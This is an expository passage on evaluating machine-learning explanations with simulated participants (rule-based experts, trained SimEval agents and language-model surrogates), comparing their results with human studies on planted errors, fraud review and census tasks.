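A rule-based expert has a list of features irrelevant to the task and objects whenever an explanation highlights one of them. This rule comes from research on correcting models through their explanations. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe CAIPI, a method that repeatedly shows a user an example, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons,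 she marks every feature weighted in the explanation that she believes is irrelevant.

The engineer's knee X-rays would often fall into the last case. The model labels a tagged knee correctly, LIME highlights the tag, and she marks the tag as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the X-ray with something else in place of the tag, gives each copy the original diagnosis, and adds them to the data used to retrain the model. Her feedback thus directly corrects the model by training it to give the same diagnosis when the tag changes.

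A program can mark irrelevant features in place of an expert when researchers already know which features those are. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that CAIPI significantly improved models' explanations in experiments on such data. Researchers can also deliberately give the program faulty knowledge, as *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) does with pictures of digits that have a decoy square in one corner. Correct feedback marks the whole square, and incomplete feedback marks only its lower half. Arbitrary feedback marks regions that contain neither the square nor the digit, as a confident but mistaken expert might.

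Real people apply such a rule less reliably. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) gave 713 people a task like the one CAIPI's user does. Participants saw blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. A program with a list of the faces' positions would get every box right. In the first of two experiments, people's boxes covered 80% of the face on average when the model's box was right, and 69% when it was wrong. The 80% figure means that people sometimes dragged a correct box away from the face.

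The order of the errors also had a small effect. On difficult photos, people who saw most of the errors early followed wrong boxes less, with an average overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other groups. A fixed rule would not show this effect because it treats every case the same way, regardless of what came before.

### Missing knowledge and missing information

Suppose an expert knows about a given fault with probability 0.6, and the explanation shows the fault with probability 0.8. The rule needs both, so if the two are independent, the expert catches

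0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

of such faults. An explanation that always showed the fault would raise this only to 60%, because in the other 40% of cases the expert would look straight at the fault and see nothing wrong. Teaching the expert about every fault, with the explanation unchanged, would raise the catch rate to 80%.

If people in a study catch 48% of planted errors, a hospital can't tell from that rate whether to look for a better explanation or train its staff. A rule-based expert can help because researchers can give it the complete list of irrelevant features, so any faults it still misses are ones the explanation didn't show.

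The assumption of independence is often wrong. Faults that stand out on a heat map, such as a tag in a corner, may also be the ones that experts have heard of. In that case the catch rate could be as high as 60%. If the map mostly shows faults they haven't heard of, the rate could be as low as 40%.

More knowledge can also bring more false alarms. In the hand X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps of a sound model highlighted the tag too. Suppose this happens with 25% of sound models. The expert who knows about the tag with probability 0.6 then objects to 15% of them, and the fully informed expert objects to 25%. Sensitivity (d′) still rises from about 1.0 to 1.5, so the training is worthwhile, but the catch rate alone would overstate its benefit.

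With real experts there is a third factor, which is how often they object when they have both the knowledge and the information to do so. Many clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues seem to have had both and still not objected. Researchers can measure this rate only by studying people. If it is 70%, the catch rate falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%.

### How a SimEval works

Researchers can write a rule only if they know what the fault looks like in an explanation, and often they don't. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by using simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. A machine-learning model, which they call the agent, replaces the participants and learns from labelled cases.

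One of their tests uses the missing-value fault that Kaur and colleagues gave to data scientists. In a census table, the average age, 38, replaces the real age of some high earners. The test has three steps.

1. **Generate the cases.** The researchers draw many smaller tables from the census data and plant the fault in a random half of them. They train a separate income model on each table. They then take a sample of records from the table and store each record with the model's prediction and an explanation of it. This bundle is one case, and its label states whether the table has the fault.
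2. **Train the agent.** The agent sees up to 1,000 labelled cases and learns to tell faulty tables from sound ones, much as human participants learn from practice questions. Each kind of explanation gets its own agent, and one more agent sees only the records and predictions. The agents are small neural networks that process the records in a case separately, add up the results and base the answer on the total, so the order of the records makes no difference.
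3. **Test the agent.** It judges 250 new cases. Since about half of them have the fault, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

The explanations were SHAP, LIME and GAM. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up one curve per feature, and the values of those curves are its explanation. The GAM agent therefore judged a different kind of income model from the other agents, so its results reflect both the model and the explanation.

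Chen and colleagues also gave the task to 80 online workers, 20 per group. The workers judged 15 practice cases with feedback and then 15 test cases without it. For each case they saw charts that summarised 1,000 records.

| Information | Agent, 1 record | Agent, 10 records | Agent, 100 records | Agent, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
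| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent's accuracy depends heavily on the number of records. The fault produces a spike at age 38, which stands out only in comparison with other ages, and a single record usually belongs to someone of a different age. This is useful to know before recruiting participants, because a study that showed them one record at a time would probably have found that SHAP doesn't help, even though 100 of the same explanations reveal the fault completely. Participants can't read 100 lists of numbers, so they need a chart.

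Chen and colleagues planted a stronger fault than Kaur and colleagues had. They changed the age of 30% of the high earners instead of 10%, because this made their charts look more like those in the earlier study. With 10%, the SHAP agent's average accuracy falls to 82.3%.

### Whether the answer is there and whether people find it

Online workers given SHAP or GAM did significantly better than those given LIME or predictions alone, and the agents showed the same large gap. But with SHAP the agent was always right, while people were wrong about a third of the time.

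Unlike the human participants, the agent reads all 1,000 values exactly, doesn't get bored, and is given up to 1,000 labelled cases instead of 15. Its accuracy therefore measures whether the explanation contains enough information to find the fault. Even when the agent scores highly, people may overlook that information or misread the chart.

The spread of the human scores suggests that with SHAP, some people found the fault and the rest got almost nothing from the explanation. If seven of the 20 workers had understood the charts and got everything right while the other 13 guessed, the average would be 67.5% and the standard deviation about 26 percentage points. The actual figures were 67.4% and 27 points. With GAM, the standard deviation was only 16 points, which fits better with many people improving a little.

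People who saw only the predictions scored 40.7%, clearly worse than guessing. They seem to have learned a misleading pattern during practice. An agent that trains on hundreds of cases is much less likely to make this mistake.

In another test, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, with an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether a greater length would raise the price. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues explained that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that making the item longer would make it more expensive, which doesn't follow. The researchers shortened the instructions for the main study. A SimEval can't reveal that instructions are confusing, because the agent never reads them.

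The furniture task also provides some of the best evidence that SimEvals can pick out good explanations, because the ranking changes:

| Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME was of little use for finding the missing-value fault, but on this task it was far ahead for both agents and people. It estimates how the prediction changes near the item in question, which is close to what the task requires. An agent that favoured the same method everywhere would have failed one of the two tests. In a third test, the agents also reproduced the ranking from a human study by Hase and Bansal, in which LIME helped people predict a model's outputs more than a method called Anchors did.

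Small differences between agents are much less useful for predicting how people will perform. In the furniture task, the SHAP agent scored 4.6 points higher than the agent with predictions alone, while people with SHAP scored 7.2 points lower than people without it, though neither difference is reliable. Chen and colleagues recommend considering only statistically significant gaps between agents, and even these don't predict the size of the gap between groups of people.

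### What a SimEval can miss

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it may mean either that the explanation doesn't contain the answer or that the agent failed to find it. For the missing-value fault with 100 records per case, the agent with SHAP reached 99.8% accuracy. When the researchers changed the network to join the records end to end instead of adding up their results, accuracy dropped to 57.9%, hardly better than guessing. It recovered to 99.5% with 4.5 times as much training data. A researcher who had started with the second design might have dropped SHAP from the human study.

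The weaker fault seems to have caused a similar problem. The 82.3% average for SHAP comes from three runs with a reported spread of 28 points, which would fit two runs near 98.5% and one at 50%. The explanations contained the answer, but one agent apparently never learned to use it. Researchers should therefore train several agents of different designs and rely on the results of the best ones, measured on cases not used to select them.

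Chen and colleagues planted wrong labels in a dog-breed classifier like the one in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues. An agent that saw the pictures and the predicted breeds detected the fault more than 95% of the time, while agents that saw heat maps instead of the predictions scored only 50% to 65%. This fits the 2020 study, where people relied mostly on the wrong labels to judge the model. But the low scores may also reflect the agents' limitations, since a network needs many examples to learn to read heat maps from scratch.

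The training also limits what a SimEval can show. By the time of the test, the agent has seen hundreds of tables with this particular fault, each labelled as faulty, so it is like a participant who has been warned very thoroughly. The engineer with the knee X-rays has had no warning, and the agent's score doesn't show whether she would think of the tag. For faults that nobody has in mind, a SimEval can rule out explanations that wouldn't help even a well-prepared person, but it can't show that the remaining explanations would help someone unprepared.

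Conversely, a real expert may succeed where the agent fails, because she knows things that aren't in the cases. A data scientist might recognise 38 as the average age in the table and immediately guess how it got there.

The main strength of SimEvals is that the setup is easy to change. An earlier version of the work, *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Plumb and colleagues, 2021), flipped 1% of the labels in four datasets and gave the agent five records per case. With SHAP, the agent detected the fault in 99.5% of cases for data on room occupancy, 93.3% for online shopping, 81.2% for the census and 71.6% for bank marketing. With GAM, it did about as well on the occupancy data but scored only 68.3% on the shopping data. Testing every combination on people would have taken several studies. However, nobody has checked these results on people, so they are best read as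 suggestions about which explanations to try.

### Simulated users with gaps in their knowledge

Researchers can also build a trained simulated user that lacks some of the knowledge a task requires. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes each user by a list of weights, one for each visual concept an image classifier relies on. The weights come from the labels the user gives to a set of pictures. One simulated user could tell red objects from orange ones but not cubes from cylinders, and another could do the reverse. The researchers then chose example pictures with heat maps to fill each user's gaps. Each simulated user learned to predict the classifier's answers well from the examples chosen for it, but not from those chosen for the other user.

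They then tested the method on 100 people, half of whom saw examples chosen by an earlier method that treats all users alike. Participants first studied only two of the four bird species or traffic signs, so that they had the same gap in knowledge as the simulated user. In the simulations, the tailored examples had mostly done better on both birds and signs. With people, they raised accuracy by 11.5% on signs, but the two groups did about equally well on birds.

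People still had other knowledge after studying two species, so the simulated user probably matched them only roughly. The study also measured forward simulation rather than error detection. The approach could still be useful for planted errors. For example, researchers could build one simulated radiologist with knowledge of hospital tags and another without it, and see which errors only the first catches.

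### Simulated fraud analysts

The tests described so far used students, online workers or no people at all. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, ran the first SimEvals on a real task that could be compared with results from real experts. They used the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, in which three fraud analysts reviewed online orders with and without explanations.

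Each simulated analyst was a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. It received each order's 112 features, the fraud model's score and, in three of the four conditions, an explanation. It was trained on 1,000 orders and tested on the 500 that the real analysts had seen in the same condition. The table gives the percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The second column gives the regret the fraud model would have had by itself on the same orders.

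| Information | Fraud model alone | Simulated analysts | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

No explanation was significantly better than the score alone for either simulated or real analysts. Martin and colleagues regard this agreement as initial evidence for running SimEvals before a human study. They also note that LIME came last in both columns.

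LIME probably ranked last mainly because its condition used harder orders. Each condition used different orders, and the fraud model's own regret was highest on the LIME orders. Compared with the fraud model, the simulated analysts reduced regret by 37% in the LIME condition and by 26% to 30% in the others. In the rest of the ranking, real analysts did best with the score alone, while simulated analysts did better with TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP.

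Martin and colleagues were concerned that a simulated analyst might just repeat the fraud model's verdict, which they call parroting. They ruled this out because the simulated analysts had lower regret than the fraud model in every condition. However, the analyst given no explanation also had lower regret than the model, so the improvement may come entirely from the order's other features. The simulated analysts used more than the fraud model's score, but they could still have ignored the explanations.

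The explanations might add little here because they are calculated from the order and the fraud model, and the simulated analyst already has the order and the model's score. When Martin and colleagues removed the order's features and left only the score and the explanation, regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2% instead of 7.1%), so the features and the explanation contain much of the same information. In the missing-value test, however, the question is about the model itself, and the explanation contains information about it that the records and predictions mostly lack.

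### Individual decisions

Simulated and real analysts can have similar averages but make very different decisions, so Martin and colleagues also checked whether both flagged the same orders. They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 means the simulated analyst's ratings are unrelated to the real analysts' decisions.

| Explanation | Fraud model's score | Simulated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.734 | 0.727 |
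| LIME | 0.695 | 0.675 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.703 | 0.731 |

Simulated analysts did not predict real analysts' decisions measurably better than the score alone, which both groups saw. The two groups tend to agree that an order with a high score is suspicious.

In the paper's comparison of decisions made with TreeInterpreter, 74 of the 498 orders were frauds. The simulated analyst flagged 46 of them (62%), while the real analysts declined or escalated 30 (41%). The simulated analyst also raised fewer false alarms, on 11% of honest orders compared with 14%. It flagged 21 frauds that the real analysts approved and missed five that they declined. So the analysts had enough information to catch many more frauds than they did, which the finding that no explanation helped doesn't show.

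### How much a matching null result proves

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample limited their statistical power. With about 75 frauds per condition, a few expensive mistakes can change the regret a lot. Based on the published confidence intervals, the difference in regret between the simulated analysts with TreeInterpreter and those with the score alone has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. To be clearly better than the score alone, an explanation would have had to cut the simulated analysts' regret roughly in half, from 9.7% to about 4.5%, and the real analysts' regret by more than a third.

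Most useful explanations would help less than that. Both studies were therefore likely to find no significant difference even if some explanations helped, so they were likely to agree with each other whether or not simulated analysts resemble real ones. Their results would have matched even if the simulated analysts had ignored every explanation.

The agreement shows that the simulation did not strongly favour an explanation that turned out to be useless to the analysts. But it supports SimEvals much less than the missing-value and furniture tests do, where the agents predicted large differences and the online workers then showed them. To get similar evidence from experts, researchers would need to test at least one explanation that clearly helps fraud analysts and others that don't, and publish the simulated ranking before the analysts start work.

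## Language models standing in for human participants

A SimEval agent learns its task from hundreds of labelled cases, without the instructions that human participants get. Researchers can instead give a language model those instructions, a case and an explanation, and ask for an answer without first training it on the task. A language model used this way is a surrogate language model, or surrogate for short. Surrogates are cheap to run, and *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covered 24,560 different experimental settings with one small model for about $7.

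### Turning a study into prompts

In 2023, Valerie Chen, Vera Liao and colleagues studied lay people who judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, with or without help from an AI. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, rebuilt this study for surrogates. They wrote a separate prompt for each case, with these parts:

- A role. The model should pretend to be a participant in a user study who knows a little about machine learning.
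- Five training examples with the correct answers, in place of the practice phase that people went through.
- The case, which lists a new person's age, education, occupation and so on.
- The AI's prediction and an explanation of it. The explanation is either a LIME score for each feature or the two most similar people in the training data, with their true incomes. The control group gets neither prediction nor explanation.
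- A request to reason step by step and then put one of the permitted answers in a marked place, where a program can find it.

The surrogate receives the LIME scores as numbers in a line of text, while people may see them in a chart, which even data scientists can misread. Because the surrogate never sees the chart, its answers won't show a researcher that the chart is confusing.

Researchers also have to decide whether to include the surrogate's earlier answers in each prompt. People carry their experience from one case to the next, but a language model without those answers starts afresh every time. This matters a lot for planted errors, because the model would then have to discover the hospital tag again in every case.

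Small changes in wording seem to matter little. Kenny and colleagues replaced one to five words in each of 150 prompts with near-synonyms, and GPT-5 mini's most common answer changed for only two. They didn't test larger changes in this way, such as a different role.

### One study, seven models

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether language models reach the same conclusions as the human participants in a study of explanations. They repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne, who compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name the reason for an AI's output. Half of the conditions concerned a familiar subject (whether a driver is over the alcohol limit) and half an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe).

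Participants first rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases. They then predicted the AI's output for 16 new cases without explanations, and stated how confident they were in each prediction. The surrogates' prompts contained only a case, a question and the list of permitted answers, and did not assign a role.

The researchers tested one version of the surrogate that kept its earlier questions and answers in the prompt, and another that answered each question in isolation. Without the earlier answers, a surrogate couldn't rate its confidence in an earlier prediction, so the researchers kept each prediction together with its confidence question. It also couldn't learn from the first 16 cases, so they added those cases to the prompt as worked examples. Surrogates with memory agreed with people more overall, but their agreement varied more from test to test.

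For each of three tasks, the original study tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the kind of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted, giving nine statistical outcomes. The best surrogates, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the nine. They did best at predicting the AI's output and worst at confidence. Bigger models were not reliably better, since the small version of Llama 3 matched people more often than the large one.

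Matching six out of nine outcomes is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every outcome were a coin toss, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of seven models matched six or more. A test can also show "no difference", and if all three results were equally likely, the chance would fall to about 26%. However, all seven models did best on the prediction task, so the matches weren't scattered at random.

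The agreement also depended on averaging. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared treating each run of a model as a separate participant with averaging several runs first. Averaging improved the agreement in 11 of 14 combinations of model and memory setting and left the other three unchanged. But it removes variation that can be informative, such as the apparent split between people who understood the SHAP charts in the missing-value test and people who didn't.

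### Five studies, fourteen models

Kenny and colleagues tested far more models on a wider range of studies. They argue that a researcher choosing between explanations mainly needs to know how they rank, so surrogates don't need to reproduce people's exact scores. They therefore measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks the explanations as people did and −1 if it reverses the order.

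The five studies cover different uses of explanations. The first is the census task (reliance). In the second, people were taught a rule about blood alcohol (teaching), and in the third, people said how keen they were to see a recommended film (engagement). In the fourth, healthcare professionals edited a model's training data (model improvement). In the fifth, people imagined that a lender had rejected their loan application and rated whether they would follow a plan for getting approved (recourse). The table gives the average correlation over the 14 models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

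| Task | Average rank correlation | Models above zero | Models with the whole interval above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 14 | 13 |
| Teaching | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | 13 | 11 |
| Reliance | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 14 | 8 |
| Model improvement | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | 12 | 5 |
| Recourse | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 14 | 14 |

A positive correlation is easy to get by chance in the teaching, reliance and model improvement tasks, because each compared only three conditions. Of the six possible orders, one gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. A model that ordered the conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time, so about seven of 14 models would do so by chance. The actual counts are clearly higher, but the models learned from similar text and worked from nearly the same materials, so they aren't 14 independent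 tests.

The intervals are also narrower than they should be. Kenny and colleagues calculated them by resampling the surrogates' answers while treating the human order as fixed, although some of the human differences may be due to chance. A narrow interval therefore means that the surrogate would give much the same order if asked again, but it doesn't show whether a new group of people would.

Unlike the other rows, the recourse row measures how strongly surrogates' willingness to follow a plan fell as the plan demanded bigger changes. Kenny and colleagues didn't have the original materials, so they tested this on 200 new plans made from German credit data. Willingness fell for every surrogate. In the original study, this relationship was only moderate in people, so a surrogate with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like them than one with 0.40.

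Agreement is highest on engagement, the task least like catching errors. Surrogates can evidently predict which explanations make a film sound appealing. But the doctors' preferences in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues showed that appeal is a poor guide to what helps.

Model improvement is the task closest to acting on an error, and its results are uncertain. The surrogate played a medical professional and had five attempts at choosing the features and patients for training a diabetes classifier. It saw information about the data, the model, or both. People in the human study did best with both, followed by the data alone and then the model alone. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive correlation with this order, but only five had an interval wholly above zero. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproduced the order perfectly, but its interval ran from −1 to 1, so its answers are compatible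 with almost any order. Two newer Claude models matched people exactly on teaching and reliance but scored −0.5 here, so a model that matches people on one task may not match them on another.

The scoring method is part of the problem. A surrogate's score was its best accuracy in five attempts, all on the same 116 patients, so one patient changes accuracy by almost 0.9 percentage points. In a sample of 420 fourth attempts, only 40 beat the previous best, 19 of them by exactly one patient. In 21% of the sample, the surrogate's reasoning contradicted figures it had been given.

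### When the order survives

Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a surrogate must put two explanations in the same order as people do. Suppose people score H₁ on average with the first explanation and H₂ with the second, and H₁ is higher. The surrogate's averages are off by some error, e₁ with the first explanation and e₂ with the second:

S₁ = H₁ + e₁ and S₂ = H₂ + e₂.

Subtracting one from the other gives

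S₁ − S₂ = (H₁ − H₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The left side is positive, and the order correct, whenever the difference between the two errors is smaller than the human gap:

|e₁ − e₂| < H₁ − H₂.

In the blood-alcohol study, people answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. The surrogates in this table are hypothetical.

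| Error with counterfactual | Error with causal | Surrogate's scores | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +11 | 73.6% and 72.4% | Kept |
| +10 | +13 | 73.6% and 74.4% | Reversed |
| +13 | +10 | 76.6% and 71.4% | Kept |

The first surrogate scores at least ten points too high with both explanations but still ranks them correctly, because most of its error is the same for both and cancels out. The second surrogate's errors differ by three points, which is more than the human gap, and it reverses the order. The third surrogate's errors also differ by three points, but in the direction that widens the gap, so the order holds. So the order is sure to hold when the errors differ by less than the human gap, but it can also hold when they differ by more.

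Nobody can check the condition in advance, because calculating a surrogate's errors requires the human scores it was supposed to replace. Researchers can only make it more plausible that the condition holds, for example by comparing explanations that people tell apart easily. Across 26 pairs of experimental conditions from four of the studies, Kenny and colleagues found that more models agreed with people when the difference between the human results was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). Surrogates therefore seem most dependable for big differences, which a small study with people would also detect.

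Asking the surrogate more often doesn't solve this, because more answers reduce the noise in S₁ and S₂ but don't change e₁ and e₂. Resampling recovered 93.4% of the surrogates' own pairwise orderings with 100 answers per condition and 96.7% with 300. Three hundred answers from one model are also not equivalent to answers from 300 people, who differ in expertise and attention in ways that repeated sampling may not reproduce.

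### Surrogates that know too much

A common reason for a surrogate's error to differ between conditions is that it knows more than the human participants. The blood-alcohol study taught people a relationship that follows from the Widmark equation, which is widely published and probably in every model's training data. A surrogate that knew the equation might score 95% in every condition. It would then overestimate human accuracy by 31.4 points with counterfactual explanations, 33.6 with causal ones and 36.0 with none, where people scored 59.0%. Its results would show no difference between the three conditions, even though the human scores differed.

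Kenny and colleagues avoided this by replacing the equation with an invented rule about five features called X1 to X5. Eight of the 14 models then put the three conditions in the same order as the human participants did. However, the surrogates and people were no longer doing the same task. Everyday ideas about drinking may help or mislead people, and the invented features remove that influence.

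Poché and colleagues found that what surrogates already knew affected whether explanations helped them. The surrogates had to predict a text classifier's answers, for example which profession it would assign to a biography. When the professions had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o mini worked out the profession itself. When names such as "surgeon" were replaced with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Three surrogates ranked the explanation methods in similar orders, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank them the same way.

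Kenny and colleagues also had trouble with biographies, which the human reliance study used in a second task. The surrogates did so well on that task without advice that there was little room for explanations to improve their performance. The researchers therefore treat the census task as their main test of reliance.

An explanation can also supply knowledge about the task rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how another language model would answer a second question about a passage. Seeing that model's step-by-step reasoning on the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's answers, but it still added an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted other models' answers. Most of the benefit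 therefore seems to come from information about the passage.

The successful fixes in these studies changed the materials, not the instructions. Telling the surrogate what it doesn't know would be much simpler, but none of the studies shows that this works. Evidence from a different setting suggests that instructions alone are unreliable. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow a user's known preferences, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the applicable preferences without any rules, but only 55.0% with all the rules written in the prompt.

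An instruction to ignore a fact is probably harder to follow than one to delete files, and certainly harder to check. If the surrogate model then gives a wrong answer, it may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had it and produced a mistake it predicts a lay person would make. In the second case, the error rate reflects the model's prediction about people instead of their actual error rate, which the study was supposed to measure.

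Telling a surrogate that it doesn't know about a planted error also reveals the error. For example, the instruction "You don't know that hospital tags can mislead a model" draws the surrogate's attention to hospital tags. Renaming the features doesn't help, because a person recognises a tag as spurious by knowing that it has nothing to do with arthritis. If the tag were renamed X4, neither a surrogate nor a radiologist could tell that it was irrelevant.

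Researchers can check a language-model surrogate by comparing its score with people's when neither has an explanation. If the surrogate scores much higher, it has too much knowledge to stand in for them. Equal scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because the surrogate and the people may have different knowledge.

Researchers can also test whether a model can reproduce the published study's results. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the average ratings in the film study, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ones. They note that a model's failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove that the result was missing from its training data or has no influence on its answers.

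### Raising the same objection as a person

Most of these surrogates rate an explanation or answer a question. Zhou and colleagues built simulated users that can object to a coding agent's responses, which is closer to catching an error. Each has a profile listing preferences with their conditions and exceptions. After the agent responds, the simulated user decides whether the response needs correcting and, if so, writes a complaint in ordinary language.

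A language model standing in for a human expert has to object when the expert would, and for the same reason. A comparison with real people should score these two abilities separately. Suppose a radiologist rejects an AI's diagnosis because the highlighted shadow is a rib, while a simulated radiologist rejects it because the image is blurred. A catch rate would count both as successes, even though the simulated radiologist's objection would lead an engineer to take sharper pictures instead of fixing how the model handles ribs.

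Zhou and colleagues checked their simulator against the correction histories of real users, but they caution that simulated feedback can't fully capture how varied and unpredictable people are over a long collaboration. Their simulated users also start with a written list of what to object to, much like the rule-based experts, which start with a list of irrelevant features. A working expert has no such list and may think of some objections only when she sees something wrong.

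None of these studies tested whether surrogates catch the same planted errors as experts. Celar and Byrne's participants were lay people, as were those in four of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues repeated. The fifth study had healthcare professionals but no planted errors. The census task comes closest, because the researchers selected cases so that the AI was wrong in about 37.5% of them. But they compared surrogates with people on overall accuracy, which combines errors the participant caught with correct advice the participant accepted.

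Preserving an order is also harder in a planted-error study, which needs both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. In the earlier invented example, explanation A raised both rates for people but slightly lowered their sensitivity (d′). A surrogate might catch 60% of errors without the explanation and 80% with it, while its false alarms rise only from 10% to 15%. Both rates would move in the same direction as people's, but the surrogate's d′ would rise from 1.53 to 1.88. A researcher relying on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that A helps people recognise errors, when it only made them more suspicious.

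## Choosing between real and simulated experts

A hospital that wants to know whether heat maps will help its radiologists catch model errors can recruit radiologists, recruit lay people, or run one of three kinds of program. These options differ in price and in many other ways.

| Participant | Cost | Control over knowledge | Repeatability | Human attention and bias | Relevance to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
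| Fixed rule | Almost nothing | Complete, since researchers write the list | Exact | None | Low |
| Trained agent | Computing time and hundreds of labelled cases | High, through the choice of training cases | Exact with the same data and settings | None | Real task and data, but no human reader |
| Surrogate language model | About a cent per answer | Poor, since nobody can remove what it has learned | Good, unless the provider changes the model | Imitates some biases, usually with less variation | Unproven for planted errors |
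| Lay participants | A few dollars per answer | High on invented tasks | Moderate, with a new sample each time | Real, but with little at stake | Limited |
| Working experts | High | Low, since they bring their own training | Poor, since few are available | Real, including habits from the job | Highest, if the task and error rate are realistic |

The cheaper prices come from a planning example in van Loon and Kanopka (2026), *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, which assumes $5 per human answer and one cent per language model prediction. With experts, availability may be a bigger obstacle than money. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the fraud analysts had to take time from their regular work, and the shop had only three of them. Experts are also hard to reuse once they know the planted fault.

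Surrogates are less repeatable than they look because companies update the models they offer online. Kenny and colleagues therefore included five models with downloadable weights, which stay the same. Surrogates' answers also tend to vary less than people's, according to several comparisons reviewed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). A later expert study planned from those answers can therefore be too small. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of human ones, a sample size based on them will be a quarter of what the study needs.

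The best choice depends on what the hospital wants to find out. A rule or a trained agent can show whether the heat map contains the evidence at all. Lay people with the same starting knowledge can show whether readers misunderstand the map. Only working radiologists can show whether it improves decisions at the hospital.

### Screening explanations before an expert study

An expert study can test only a few explanations, so researchers can use evaluations that need fewer resources to decide which ones to include. Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with a concrete task, defined with people who know the field, and a list of candidates that includes alternatives to explanations. Researchers then work up through Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, from measures without participants to tests with experts on the real task. Simulations on the real task's data add a stage before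 any people take part.

Their work on peer review shows why the list of methods should be broad. Participants had to match documents, a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made them more confident but led to worse decisions than the model's score alone. Participants did better than in either case with a method designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents without trying to explain the model. A list of only standard explanations would have contained nothing worth showing to experts.

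Researchers can also use simulated participants to find flaws in a planned study before using scarce real ones. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that does this by sending simulated users through a website. Five researchers examined the records of 60 simulated users on a shopping site and found the data "very helpful" for improving the study, although it was "not like real humans". This use of simulation is fairly safe because researchers can check for themselves whether a suspected flaw, such as a confusing instruction, is real.

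Screening is riskier because it can discard an explanation that people would have used well, and nobody would find out because no person would ever see it. If a useless explanation gets through, the expert study will probably expose it, at some expense.

Suppose three of ten candidate explanations would help radiologists, and a simulation passes 80% of the useful ones and 30% of the useless ones. On average, 2.4 useful and 2.1 useless explanations remain, so the expert study has fewer than half as many to test. But if the simulation's mistakes are independent, the chance that it discards at least one useful explanation is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If only one of the ten would help, the simulation has a 20% chance of discarding it. In that case the expert study would find no benefit, and the researchers might conclude that explanations don't help radiologists.

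Real screens may be much worse than this one. Hullman and colleagues describe Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, surrogates reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, passing its screen would not be evidence that an effect exists in people. Those experiments didn't test explanations, for which the rates may differ.

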